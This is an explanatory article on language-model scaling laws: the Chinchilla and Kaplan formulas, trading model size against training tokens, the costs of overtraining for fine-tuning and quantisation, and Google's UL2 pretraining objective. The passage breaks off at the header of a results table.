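# Can training compute substitute for model size? Scaling laws and the UL2 results

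## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they hold fixed?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. For language models, those resources are the size of the model, the amount of training text and the amount of computation. Developers fit these formulas to many small training runs and extrapolate from them to plan large runs, which are usually too expensive to repeat. If a developer cannot or does not want to build a larger model, the formulas can also help estimate how much of the performance gap more training could close. Each formula describes one way of training one kind of network, so a better method might beat its predictions with the same resources.

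A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its *parameters* are its adjustable numbers, and their count, N, is the model's size. Software splits text into word pieces called *tokens* before the model processes it, and D is the number of tokens in training. *Training compute*, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

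*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not train on. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−2, or about 13.5%. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, about 7.4 in this example. *Downstream performance* means scores on tasks such as question answering. Lower loss tends to come with better scores, but the laws in this section predict only the loss.

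### Counting compute

A simple rule links the three quantities. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, added these up to 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

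C ≈ 6 × N × D

For OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the estimated training compute is 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives 3.14 × 10^23 because it uses the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. The paper leaves out the attention operation, in which the network compares tokens with one another, on the grounds that it is typically under 10% of the total.

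Models of very different sizes can use similar amounts of training compute, because compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts the training compute of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is somewhat more than GPT-3 used, though Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of the parameters.

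The rule is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for them N has to be the number of *active* parameters. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, but *ÜberWeb* counts only the 13 billion that are active per token.

### The Chinchilla law

The most widely used formula for loss comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers (the type of network behind most current language models), ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

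L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The law is named after Chinchilla, the model built to test its predictions. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for finite size, the gap that would remain between a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters and the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since a real run takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The *scaling exponents* α and β set how fast each penalty shrinks. Because the two penalties add, extra tokens can push B/D^β towards zero but do not change A/N^α.

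If training compute is fixed, with C ≈ 6ND, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The loss penalty for limited model size then falls while the penalty for limited data rises, and the split that minimizes the loss is called *compute-optimal*. The optimal N grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β), and the optimal D grows as C^(1−a). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. A method's *compute-performance frontier* is the best performance it can reach at each level of compute.

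### Why the first two laws disagreed

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had instead found that the optimal model size grows as C^0.73 and the optimal number of tokens only as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and most of the largest models of the next two years trained on around 300 billion tokens, almost regardless of their size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent a in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so size and data should grow about equally, each roughly 3.2 times for ten times the compute.

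DeepMind then tested this at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task, including MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, where it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

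Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the 0.73 exponent Kaplan's team reported. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and Kaplan's team had not matched its gradual decay to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing the older result and then fixing one problem at a time. They started with an exponent of 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had before correcting for batch size. Counting the compute of the network's final layer lowered it to 0.71, and shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the decay to each run lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and optimiser settings for each model size closed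 the remaining gap, giving an exponent of 0.50 without any decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the two laws to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left embedding parameters (the numbers that represent each vocabulary item) out of N. These make up a large share of the total in the very small models of the 2020 study, though they hardly matter in large ones. When Pearce and Song applied Chinchilla's law to small models and left embedding parameters out of N, they got an apparent exponent between 0.74 and 0.78.

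The two accounts differ over how much the training settings contributed, but both reject the learning-rate decay explanation. Porian's sequence is more instructive here because changing warm-up length and batch size moved one of the formula's exponents, even though neither setting appears in the formula.

### Correcting the constants

Hoffmann's third estimate, which comes from fitting the formula directly, also had a problem. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 training runs from a figure in the original paper and refitted the law.

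| | Original fit | Re-fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Optimal tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

Two mistakes explain the difference. The published paper rounded β to 0.28, which is enough to bias the predictions. More importantly, the fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, as the original team confirmed. Stopping early also made the confidence intervals implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with how the team trained Chinchilla.

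With the re-fitted constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.000 nats, and Chinchilla's is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974. The terms are, in order, the floor that training cannot reduce, the size penalty and the data penalty. Gopher's data penalty is much larger than its size penalty, while Chinchilla's two penalties are nearly equal. Chinchilla's total loss is only 0.026 nats lower, but its two penalties together are about 14% smaller than Gopher's.

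### How far to trust the law

The advice on splitting compute is fairly robust to errors in the parameter counts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper do not match the architectures it describes. They tried three interpretations of the counts, which differ by up to 15.2% for some models, and the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 under all three. They then distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by a constant changed the ratio but kept it the same across compute budgets. Adding a constant to every count made the ratio drift as compute grew, and so did errors that ran in opposite directions for small and large models. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly an additive error, so this result fits with Pearce and Song's explanation of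 the older law.

Moderate errors in the split between model size and data also waste little compute. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the popular method of fitting a parabola to runs of equal compute overestimates the optimal number of tokens by about 60% on the data Meta published for Llama 3. That error wastes an estimated 6.5% of the training budget. Loss changes slowly near the optimum, so model size and data substitute for each other quite well in that range.

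Schaeffer's result is narrower than it may look, though, because it takes the form of the equation for granted. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, at Meta, tested the form itself and found that the simple sum goes wrong by up to several percent where N and D are far out of balance. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

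With k = 1, this form reduces to the Chinchilla law. Any other value lets the benefit of extra data depend on model size, and in the experiments, scaling both together lowered the loss by more than their separate effects would suggest. The extra exponent cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The two forms also give optimal ratios of tokens to parameters that diverge with scale and differ a hundredfold at the compute of frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with a universal rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The difference matters even more to anyone who wants to train a smaller model for longer, because the Chinchilla law's simple sum is least accurate for small models with very long training.

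Long extrapolations of the loss are even less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and searched for scaling-law constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extrapolated these fits to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the dataset, the most and least optimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss, a difference that a single fitted curve doesn't show.

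### What the constants contain

N and D are the law's only inputs, so everything else that affects the loss has to be reflected in the values of E, A, B, α and β. Porian and colleagues note in a footnote that L(N, D) would ideally be the loss of the best architecture of size N under the best training method for D tokens, but in practice researchers try one configuration per point and rely on earlier tuning.

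One factor the original law holds fixed is the *optimiser*, the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter updates. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites a 40% gain in compute efficiency from replacing the usual optimiser, AdamW, with a newer one called Muon. N and D can be the same with either optimiser, so the difference has to appear in the law's constants. The original law also doesn't account for a badly tuned learning rate or batch size. *ArchSpace* (2026) adds terms that raise the predicted loss as either setting moves away from its best value. Czech and colleagues list other published extensions that turn fixed factors into variables, including data quality, repeated data and numerical precision.

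Scaling laws also implicitly hold data quality fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on other datasets and got an a of 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code, so the optimal split barely moved. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek, which found that the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower with better data.

The remaining two are architecture and objective. The *pretraining objective* is the prediction task a model trains on before any adaptation. The GPT models use *causal language modelling*, which means predicting each token from the tokens before it. A *decoder-only* model does this with a single stack of layers in which each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. An *encoder-decoder* model has two stacks. The encoder processes an input text in both directions, and the decoder then uses the result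 to produce an output one token at a time. Each token passes through only about half of an encoder-decoder's parameters, so 6ND overstates its training compute by a factor of about two.

The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws both describe next-token prediction, and their main experiments used decoder-only transformers. Unlike a new optimiser, a new training objective changes what the loss measures. Google's UL2 method of 2022, for example, mixes several objectives in which the model restores stretches removed from a text. Its training loss cannot be compared directly with a next-token loss to judge which model is better. A fair comparison needs a common measure, such as next-token loss for both models or downstream scores.

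### Three ways to move the frontier

Researchers compare improvements as different as a new optimiser and a new objective by converting them into compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define the *compute-equivalent gain* as C′/C. Here C is the compute used to train a model with the new method, and C′ is the estimated compute the old method would need to reach the same performance, with optimal training in both cases. Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to techniques used after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, but the definition works for any improvement. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be equivalent to five times the compute overall, because many techniques help only with certain tasks.

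Gopher and Chinchilla are an example in which the new method is the compute-optimal split between model size and training data. Under the re-fitted law, an optimal split would have reached Gopher's predicted loss with about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, while Gopher used about 5 × 10^23, so the compute gain is about 2.

Whether such a figure carries over to other budgets depends on which part of the frontier has moved. With the optimal split at every budget, the Chinchilla law reduces to

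L(C) = E + K/C^γ

where K is a constant and γ = αβ/(α + β), about 0.178 with the re-fitted values. Ten times the compute then removes about a third of the loss above the floor, and halving that part takes about 49 times the compute.

A new method might lower K and change nothing else. This is a *constant multiplier*, with the same compute-equivalent gain at every budget. Because γ is small, a modest reduction in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. Lowering K by 10% gives a gain of about 1.8 at any model size.

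The gain from a method with a *different exponent* changes with scale. If γ rises by 10%, to 0.196, the gain grows by a factor of 1.26 with every tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 2 at 10^22 FLOP would become about 6 at 10^27. Such a method could even perform worse than the old one in small tests but better at larger scales.

A *lower floor* E produces a compute gain that grows with scale. The change hardly shows while the penalties for size and data are large. As they shrink, the old method needs more and more compute to keep up, and once the new method's loss drops below the old floor, no amount is enough and the gain is infinite. No method can get below the entropy of the text, but the fitted E is only an extrapolation of one method's loss to unlimited size and data, and it may well include limitations of that method.

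Researchers disagree about which case is normal. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that changes to architecture and data alter the coefficients but not the exponents, while *Fast and Simplex* (2025) describes most techniques as shifting the floor, E. The two are hard to separate partly because a change in the fitted floor can be offset by a change in the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a floor, and the exponents differed by nearly a factor of two.

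## How far can longer training make up for a smaller model?

With unlimited fresh text and a fixed architecture and training objective, longer training can make up for a fairly large cut in model size. The extra compute needed is small at first but climbs very steeply as the model shrinks. If the Chinchilla law holds, a model below roughly a seventh of the compute-optimal size can't match the compute-optimal model, however much text it is trained on.

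### Matching a larger model's loss

In the Chinchilla law, the loss above the floor is the sum of a size penalty, s = A/N^α, and a data penalty, d = B/D^β. Now take a model with r times fewer parameters and train it on m times as many tokens. Its size penalty rises to r^α × s, and its data penalty falls to d/m^β. The two models have the same loss when

r^α × s + d/m^β = s + d

and solving for m gives

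m = [1 − (s/d)(r^α − 1)]^(−1/β)

Training compute changes by a factor of m/r, because each token costs r times less.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted, its size penalty is 0.0815 nats and its data penalty is 0.0752. Halving the model's size multiplies the size penalty by 2^0.3478, or 1.27, which adds 0.022 nats. Offsetting that increase requires cutting the data penalty to 0.053, which takes 2.6 times as many tokens. Since the smaller model needs half the compute per token, total training compute rises by only 30%.

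| Model size | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| 35 billion (half) | 3.6 trillion (2.6×) | 104 | 1.3× |
| 23 billion (a third) | 9.5 trillion (6.8×) | 410 | 2.3× |
| 17.5 billion (a quarter) | 29 trillion (21×) | 1,700 | 5.2× |
| 14 billion (a fifth) | 137 trillion (98×) | 9,800 | 20× |
| 10.7 billion or less | no finite amount | – | – |

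The limit in the last row occurs where the bracket in the formula for m reaches zero, which is when r^α = 1 + d/s. For Chinchilla, this is r = 6.55, or a model with 10.7 billion parameters. At that size, the size penalty alone is 0.157 nats, as much as both of Chinchilla's penalties together. The smaller model could match Chinchilla's loss only if its data penalty were zero, which would take infinitely many tokens.

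If the larger model is exactly compute-optimal, the same limit applies at every scale. The ratio of the two penalties is then fixed at d/s = α/β, so the largest possible reduction in model size is r = (1 + α/β)^(1/α), or about 6.8 with the re-fitted constants. A model with less than about 15% of the optimal number of parameters can't match the larger model's loss, however long it trains. The blog Educating Silicon calculated that a model at 15% of the optimal size, just above the limit, would need almost 600,000 times the compute.

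### How much depends on the constants

These figures depend heavily on the fitted constants. With the constants originally estimated for Chinchilla, a half-size model needs 1.83 times the tokens and 8% less training compute than Chinchilla. A quarter-size model needs 4.8 times the tokens and 1.2 times the compute, and the limit drops from 10.7 to 3.9 billion parameters. With the rounded constants printed in the 2022 paper, even the quarter-size model takes 7% less compute to train than Chinchilla, and the limit is 2.9 billion.

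The original fit gives Chinchilla a data penalty of 0.142 nats, almost twice the re-fitted value, so under that fit extra text can lower the loss much more. The re-fit corrects the original's errors, so its less favorable numbers are the ones to use. But they are still extrapolations, because the training runs behind both fits went up to only about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The table's lower rows are far outside that range.

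The revised law of Videau and colleagues, which raises the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, also implies a limit. Under this law, two models have equal loss exactly when their sums are equal, so the formula for m has the same form. Its constants differ, so the limit has a different value.

### Do overtrained models follow the law?

*Overtraining* means training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. It is different from overfitting, where a model does well on its training text but badly on new text. Most scaling studies stay close to the compute-optimal ratio, so it was unclear whether their formulas would hold for heavily overtrained models.

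Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on three web-text collections, with between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. To make the dependence on overtraining visible, they rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D/N, assuming that α and β are equal:

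L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η), with η = α/2

Here a and b are rescaled versions of A and B. The ratio M affects only the factor in front of C^(−η), so the exponent should be the same however overtrained the models are. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor should fall along parallel lines, one for each ratio. The measured losses roughly followed this pattern for ratios from 20 to 640.

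A given degree of overtraining therefore multiplies the compute required by about the same factor at every scale. According to Educating Silicon's figures from the re-fitted law, a model with 30% of the optimal parameters needs 8.9 times the tokens and 2.7 times the compute, so its ratio of tokens to parameters is about 30 times the optimal ratio.

Gadre and colleagues then fitted the formula to five small models, four trained on 20 tokens per parameter and one on 320. Training all five took 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The fit predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, although training that model took 300 times as much compute as the five small ones combined. It was equally accurate for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

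That is a good result for planning a run, but it's less impressive for choosing between similar options. On a loss of 2 to 3 nats, 0.7% is 0.014 to 0.021 nats, while the whole gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is 0.026 nats under the re-fitted Chinchilla law.

Downstream scores were harder to predict. Average error on 17 tasks fell smoothly as loss fell, and a formula fitted to this relationship predicted the average to within 3.6% for the overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model and 0.05% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. When the researchers left the training run that used the most compute out of the fit, the prediction for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was off by 10.6%. Predictions for individual tasks were often too inaccurate to be useful. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, the predicted error rate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was off by 26% to 82%,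 depending on the training text.

The study tuned its training settings only at 20 tokens per parameter, so the overtrained models may have been somewhat worse than they could have been. It also stopped at 640 tokens per parameter. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sardana and colleagues in which the loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

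### Why developers overtrain anyway

Overtraining wastes training compute by definition, but developers do it because small models take less compute to run. Running a finished model, known as *inference*, needs only the forward pass and takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A half-size Chinchilla saves 7 × 10^10 FLOP on every token it processes. Its extra training takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so it uses less compute overall than Chinchilla after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. The quarter-size model matches Chinchilla's total compute after about 24 trillion tokens, but it takes about 66 trillion to match the half-size model's. Small models also need less memory, which can determine whether a model runs on a phone.

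The number of tokens per parameter in openly released models has grown enormously:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Gemma 7B | 6 trillion | 860 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 trillion | 890 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 4,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36 trillion | 21,000 |

The figures in the first three rows come from *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Its appendix describes the ratios as multiples of the recommended ratio, but they are tokens per parameter. Llama 2 7B is therefore at about 15 times the Chinchilla ratio, not 290 times. Larger models in the same families are much less overtrained. Llama 3 70B, for example, was trained on about 200 tokens per parameter.

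Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba released in 2025, was trained at about a thousand times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. Under the re-fitted law, a model with 9.4 billion parameters and 190 billion tokens would match its loss with about a thirty-fourth of the training compute. This is a rough illustration, since the constants describe DeepMind's data and training method and the ratio is far beyond any in the fit. Still, the size penalty makes up about 93% of Qwen3-1.7B's predicted loss above the floor, so more text could hardly improve the model. On this estimate, the extra training compute gave Alibaba a model that takes 5.5 times less compute to run than the larger one.

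The case for overtraining is stronger when users sample many answers to each question. Roberts and colleagues fixed one budget for training and another for inference, then let smaller models make more attempts. They scored models by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The inference budget allowed one attempt by a model with 901 million parameters or 27 attempts by one with 37 million. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the 37-million-parameter model, trained on roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter, scored 49.9%. The best compute-optimal model, which had 455 million parameters and made about two attempts, scored 27.3%. Overtrained models scored highest on all eight tasks.

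However, pass@k makes this strategy look better than it is, because it assumes someone can recognise the correct answer among the attempts. That's realistic for a program with tests or a proof that software can check, but much less so for an open-ended question. All the models in the study also had fewer than a billion parameters, and several of the winning scores were very low, such as 1.4% against 0.3% on OpenBookQA's science questions.

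### Harder to fine-tune

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Springer and colleagues found that very long pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse even while the pretrained model keeps improving, which they call *catastrophic overtraining*.

Springer and colleagues' main example is OLMo-1B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training run. They fine-tuned these snapshots on instruction data, choosing the best learning rate for each. After fine-tuning, the snapshot pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on the ARC science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a snapshot pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

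OLMo-7B showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be more robust, but OLMo-7B may also not have trained for long enough to show the decline. Three trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter.

The snapshots also differ in more than their token count, because the learning rate falls during pretraining. Springer and colleagues therefore trained separate models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling to zero in every run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, the damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining, until it outweighed the benefit of the extra text. Similarly, even with the fine-tuning learning rate tuned for each model, long pretraining eventually worsened predictions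 of ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets. On two of the six, it also worsened results on the fine-tuning task itself.

This is good evidence that the effect exists, but weak evidence against moderate overtraining. OLMo-1B's fine-tuned performance was still improving at the 1.5-trillion-token snapshot, which had 75 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. A half-size Chinchilla, at 104 tokens per parameter, would be far below the range where OLMo-1B declined. In the repeated-sampling experiments by Roberts and colleagues, fine-tuning somewhat reduced the best amount of overtraining, but the overtrained models still outperformed the compute-optimal ones. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the best overtrained model scored 56.1% after standard fine-tuning, against 29.0% for the best compute-optimal model.

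### Harder to compress

*Quantisation* stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model takes less memory and runs more cheaply. The rounding raises the loss. In Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, the added loss for a model quantised after training follows

δ = c × (D^p / N^q) × e^(−P/g)

where P is the number of bits and c, p, q and g are fitted constants. The exponents p and q came out similar, so the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. For a model of fixed size, there is then a point beyond which more pretraining makes the quantised model worse, and the smallest models in the study reached it at low precision.

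Overtraining and quantisation are both ways to make inference cheaper. If the formula holds, a developer who uses both saves less than the sum of what each would save alone.

The experiments behind the formula were small. The main runs used 30 to 220 million parameters and at most 26 billion tokens, so only the smallest models came close to 1,000 tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues also checked their predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, but with 26 billion tokens, a model of that size has only about 15 tokens per parameter. The check supports the formula at larger sizes but doesn't test it on larger models that are heavily overtrained.

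### Is the number of tokens to blame?

Later work suggests that part of the damage comes from how developers end pretraining. The key quantity is *sharpness*, or how quickly the loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage from a small change Δ to the parameters as

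increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change and κ is the sharpness in its direction. Fine-tuning and quantisation both change the parameters, so a sharper model should suffer more from either.

Sharpness tends to rise when the learning rate falls, because large steps push training out of very sharp regions, while small steps let it settle there. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, examined two models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase, even as the token count grew, and rose steeply when the learning rate fell. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate,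 rather than the token count alone, drives the effect, but acknowledge that their evidence is partly correlational.

Quantisation shows a similar pattern. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), small models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens had comparable quantisation error once the learning rate had decayed. The error rose sharply during the decay. This is hard to reconcile with a law in which the damage from quantisation grows steadily with tokens per parameter.

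The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation, because it fell to zero in all of Springer's controlled runs and the longer runs still produced more fragile models. However, longer runs may also spend more steps at low learning rates when the decay is gradual, which would make the effects of the schedule's shape and the token count hard to separate.

If sharpness is the cause, developers can reduce it without giving up the extra tokens. Watts and colleagues used *sharpness-aware minimization*, a training method that searches for parameter values where the loss stays low even when those values change slightly. It roughly doubles the computation in each step, so they applied it only near the end of pretraining. They took OLMo 2 1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either this method or the standard recipe. The sharpness-aware version scored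 slightly lower at first, 42.9 against 43.2 on the model's benchmark suite, but it lost 31% less of its performance after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and 40% less after 4-bit quantisation. The method brought no improvement after fine-tuning on a music dataset.

Changes to fine-tuning also help. Rofin and colleagues found that lower learning rates preserved more of a model's general abilities at the same fine-tuning loss. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), overtrained models deteriorated less when fine-tuning included some pretraining text or moved gradually from the pretraining task to the new one.

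## How does UL2 work, and did its 20-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3?

UL2, short for Unified Language Learner, is a method of pretraining language models that Google researchers introduced in 2022. The comparisons so far held the pretraining objective fixed, but UL2 changes it by replacing a single prediction task with a mixture of seven. In *UL2*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) reported that their 20-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on a standard set of language tasks.

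UL2's average score was higher than GPT-3's, at 63.0 against 61.2. But GPT-3's average includes a zero on a task where guessing would score about 50, and without that task GPT-3 is ahead. There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that mixing objectives made models much better at working from a prompt than T5-style gap-filling alone did, while hardly changing how well a GPT-like model predicts ordinary text.

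### Every objective as gap-filling

In 2022, developers mostly chose between two training objectives. GPT-3 and similar models used causal language modelling. T5, an encoder-decoder model that Google published in 2019, used *span corruption*, in which the model learns to restore short stretches removed from a text. According to *UL2 20B* (Tay and Dehghani, 2022), models like T5 do well after fine-tuning but struggle when the task appears only in a prompt, while causal models work well from prompts but may do less well after fine-tuning.

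UL2 treats both objectives as settings of one procedure with three parameters, written (μ, r, n). Here μ is the average length of a removed stretch, or *span*, r is the fraction of tokens removed, and n is the number of spans. For a text of L tokens, the procedure is:

1. Choose spans with an average length of μ that together cover a fraction r of the text. Unless n is fixed, this takes about r × L/μ spans.
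2. Cut out the spans and leave a numbered marker in each gap. The result is the *input*.
3. Join the removed spans together, each after its marker. This is the *target*.
4. Train the model to read the input and write the target one token at a time. Only the target counts towards the loss.

Causal language modelling is roughly the setting μ = L, r = 1, n = 1, where one gap covers the whole text. In *prefix language modelling*, the model reads an opening of P tokens and continues it. This corresponds to μ = L − P, r = 1 − P/L, n = 1, and the gap must run to the end of the text. Unlike a causal model, a prefix model can interpret each word of the opening using the words after it as well as those before it.

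UL2 combines three types of denoising. *R-denoising* (regular) is T5's span corruption, which removes 15% of the text in short spans. *S-denoising* (sequential) is prefix language modelling. *X-denoising* (extreme), as Tay and colleagues define it, removes spans of at least about 12 tokens, at least 30% of the text, or both.

Take the sentence "The keeper of the old lighthouse on the northern cape wrote down every passing ship until the winter of 1911", and count each of its 20 words as one token:

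| Type | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| R (3 words removed) | The keeper of the old lighthouse on the northern cape (gap 1) passing ship until the winter of 1911 | (gap 1) wrote down every |
| S (5 words removed) | The keeper of the old lighthouse on the northern cape wrote down every passing ship | until the winter of 1911 |
| X (10 words removed) | The (gap 1) old lighthouse on (gap 2) down every passing (gap 3) winter of 1911 | (gap 1) keeper of the (gap 2) the northern cape wrote (gap 3) ship until the |

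The R version is fairly easy because the words on both sides narrow down the answer. In the S version, the model sees only the preceding text and must write a plausible continuation. The X version still has context on both sides, but so little that the model must reconstruct much of the sentence.

The full mixture has seven settings. For a passage of 512 tokens, they work out as follows:

| Type | Average span (μ) | Share removed (r) | Tokens removed | Gaps |
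|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | 15% | 77 | about 26 |
| R | 8 | 15% | 77 | about 10 |
| S | 128 (a quarter of the text) | 25% | 128 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 50% | 256 | about 85 |
| X | 8 | 50% | 256 | 32 |
| X | 64 | 15% | 77 | about 1 |
| X | 64 | 50% | 256 | 4 |

Each setting supplies about a seventh of the training examples, so the model predicts about 31% of the text on average. A causal model predicts all of it, so UL2 gets fewer than a third as many predictions from the same passage, though most of them use context from both sides. With plain span corruption, the model predicts only 15% of the text, and Tay and colleagues see predicting a larger share as one advantage of extreme denoising.

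The mixture contains no causal language modelling, because Tay and colleagues considered it a special case of prefix language modelling. A later version for decoder-only models added causal language modelling, according to *Birdie* (2024), a paper that tests UL2's objective on a different type of network.

UL2 also adds a *mode token* to each pretraining input to indicate whether the task is R, S or X. A user can later add one of these tokens to a prompt to try to get the behaviour the model learned in that mode. The released 20-billion-parameter model uses the labels NLU (language understanding) for R, S2S (sequence to sequence) for S and NLG (language generation) for X.

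### The small-scale comparison

Tay and colleagues first compared training objectives on small models. They used decoders with 167 million parameters and encoder-decoders with 335 million. The two types take about the same compute per token. They trained every model on about 32 billion tokens of C4, a collection of filtered English web text.

They then tested each model after fine-tuning and in *one-shot* tests, where the prompt contains a single worked example and the model gets no further training. The tasks were SuperGLUE (eight tests of language understanding), XSum (summarising news articles), SGD (writing replies in a dialogue) and ToTTo (describing data from a table). The last three are scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with a human-written text.

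| Model | SuperGLUE, fine-tuned | SuperGLUE, one-shot | XSum, one-shot | SGD, one-shot | ToTTo, one-shot | Loss on C4 |
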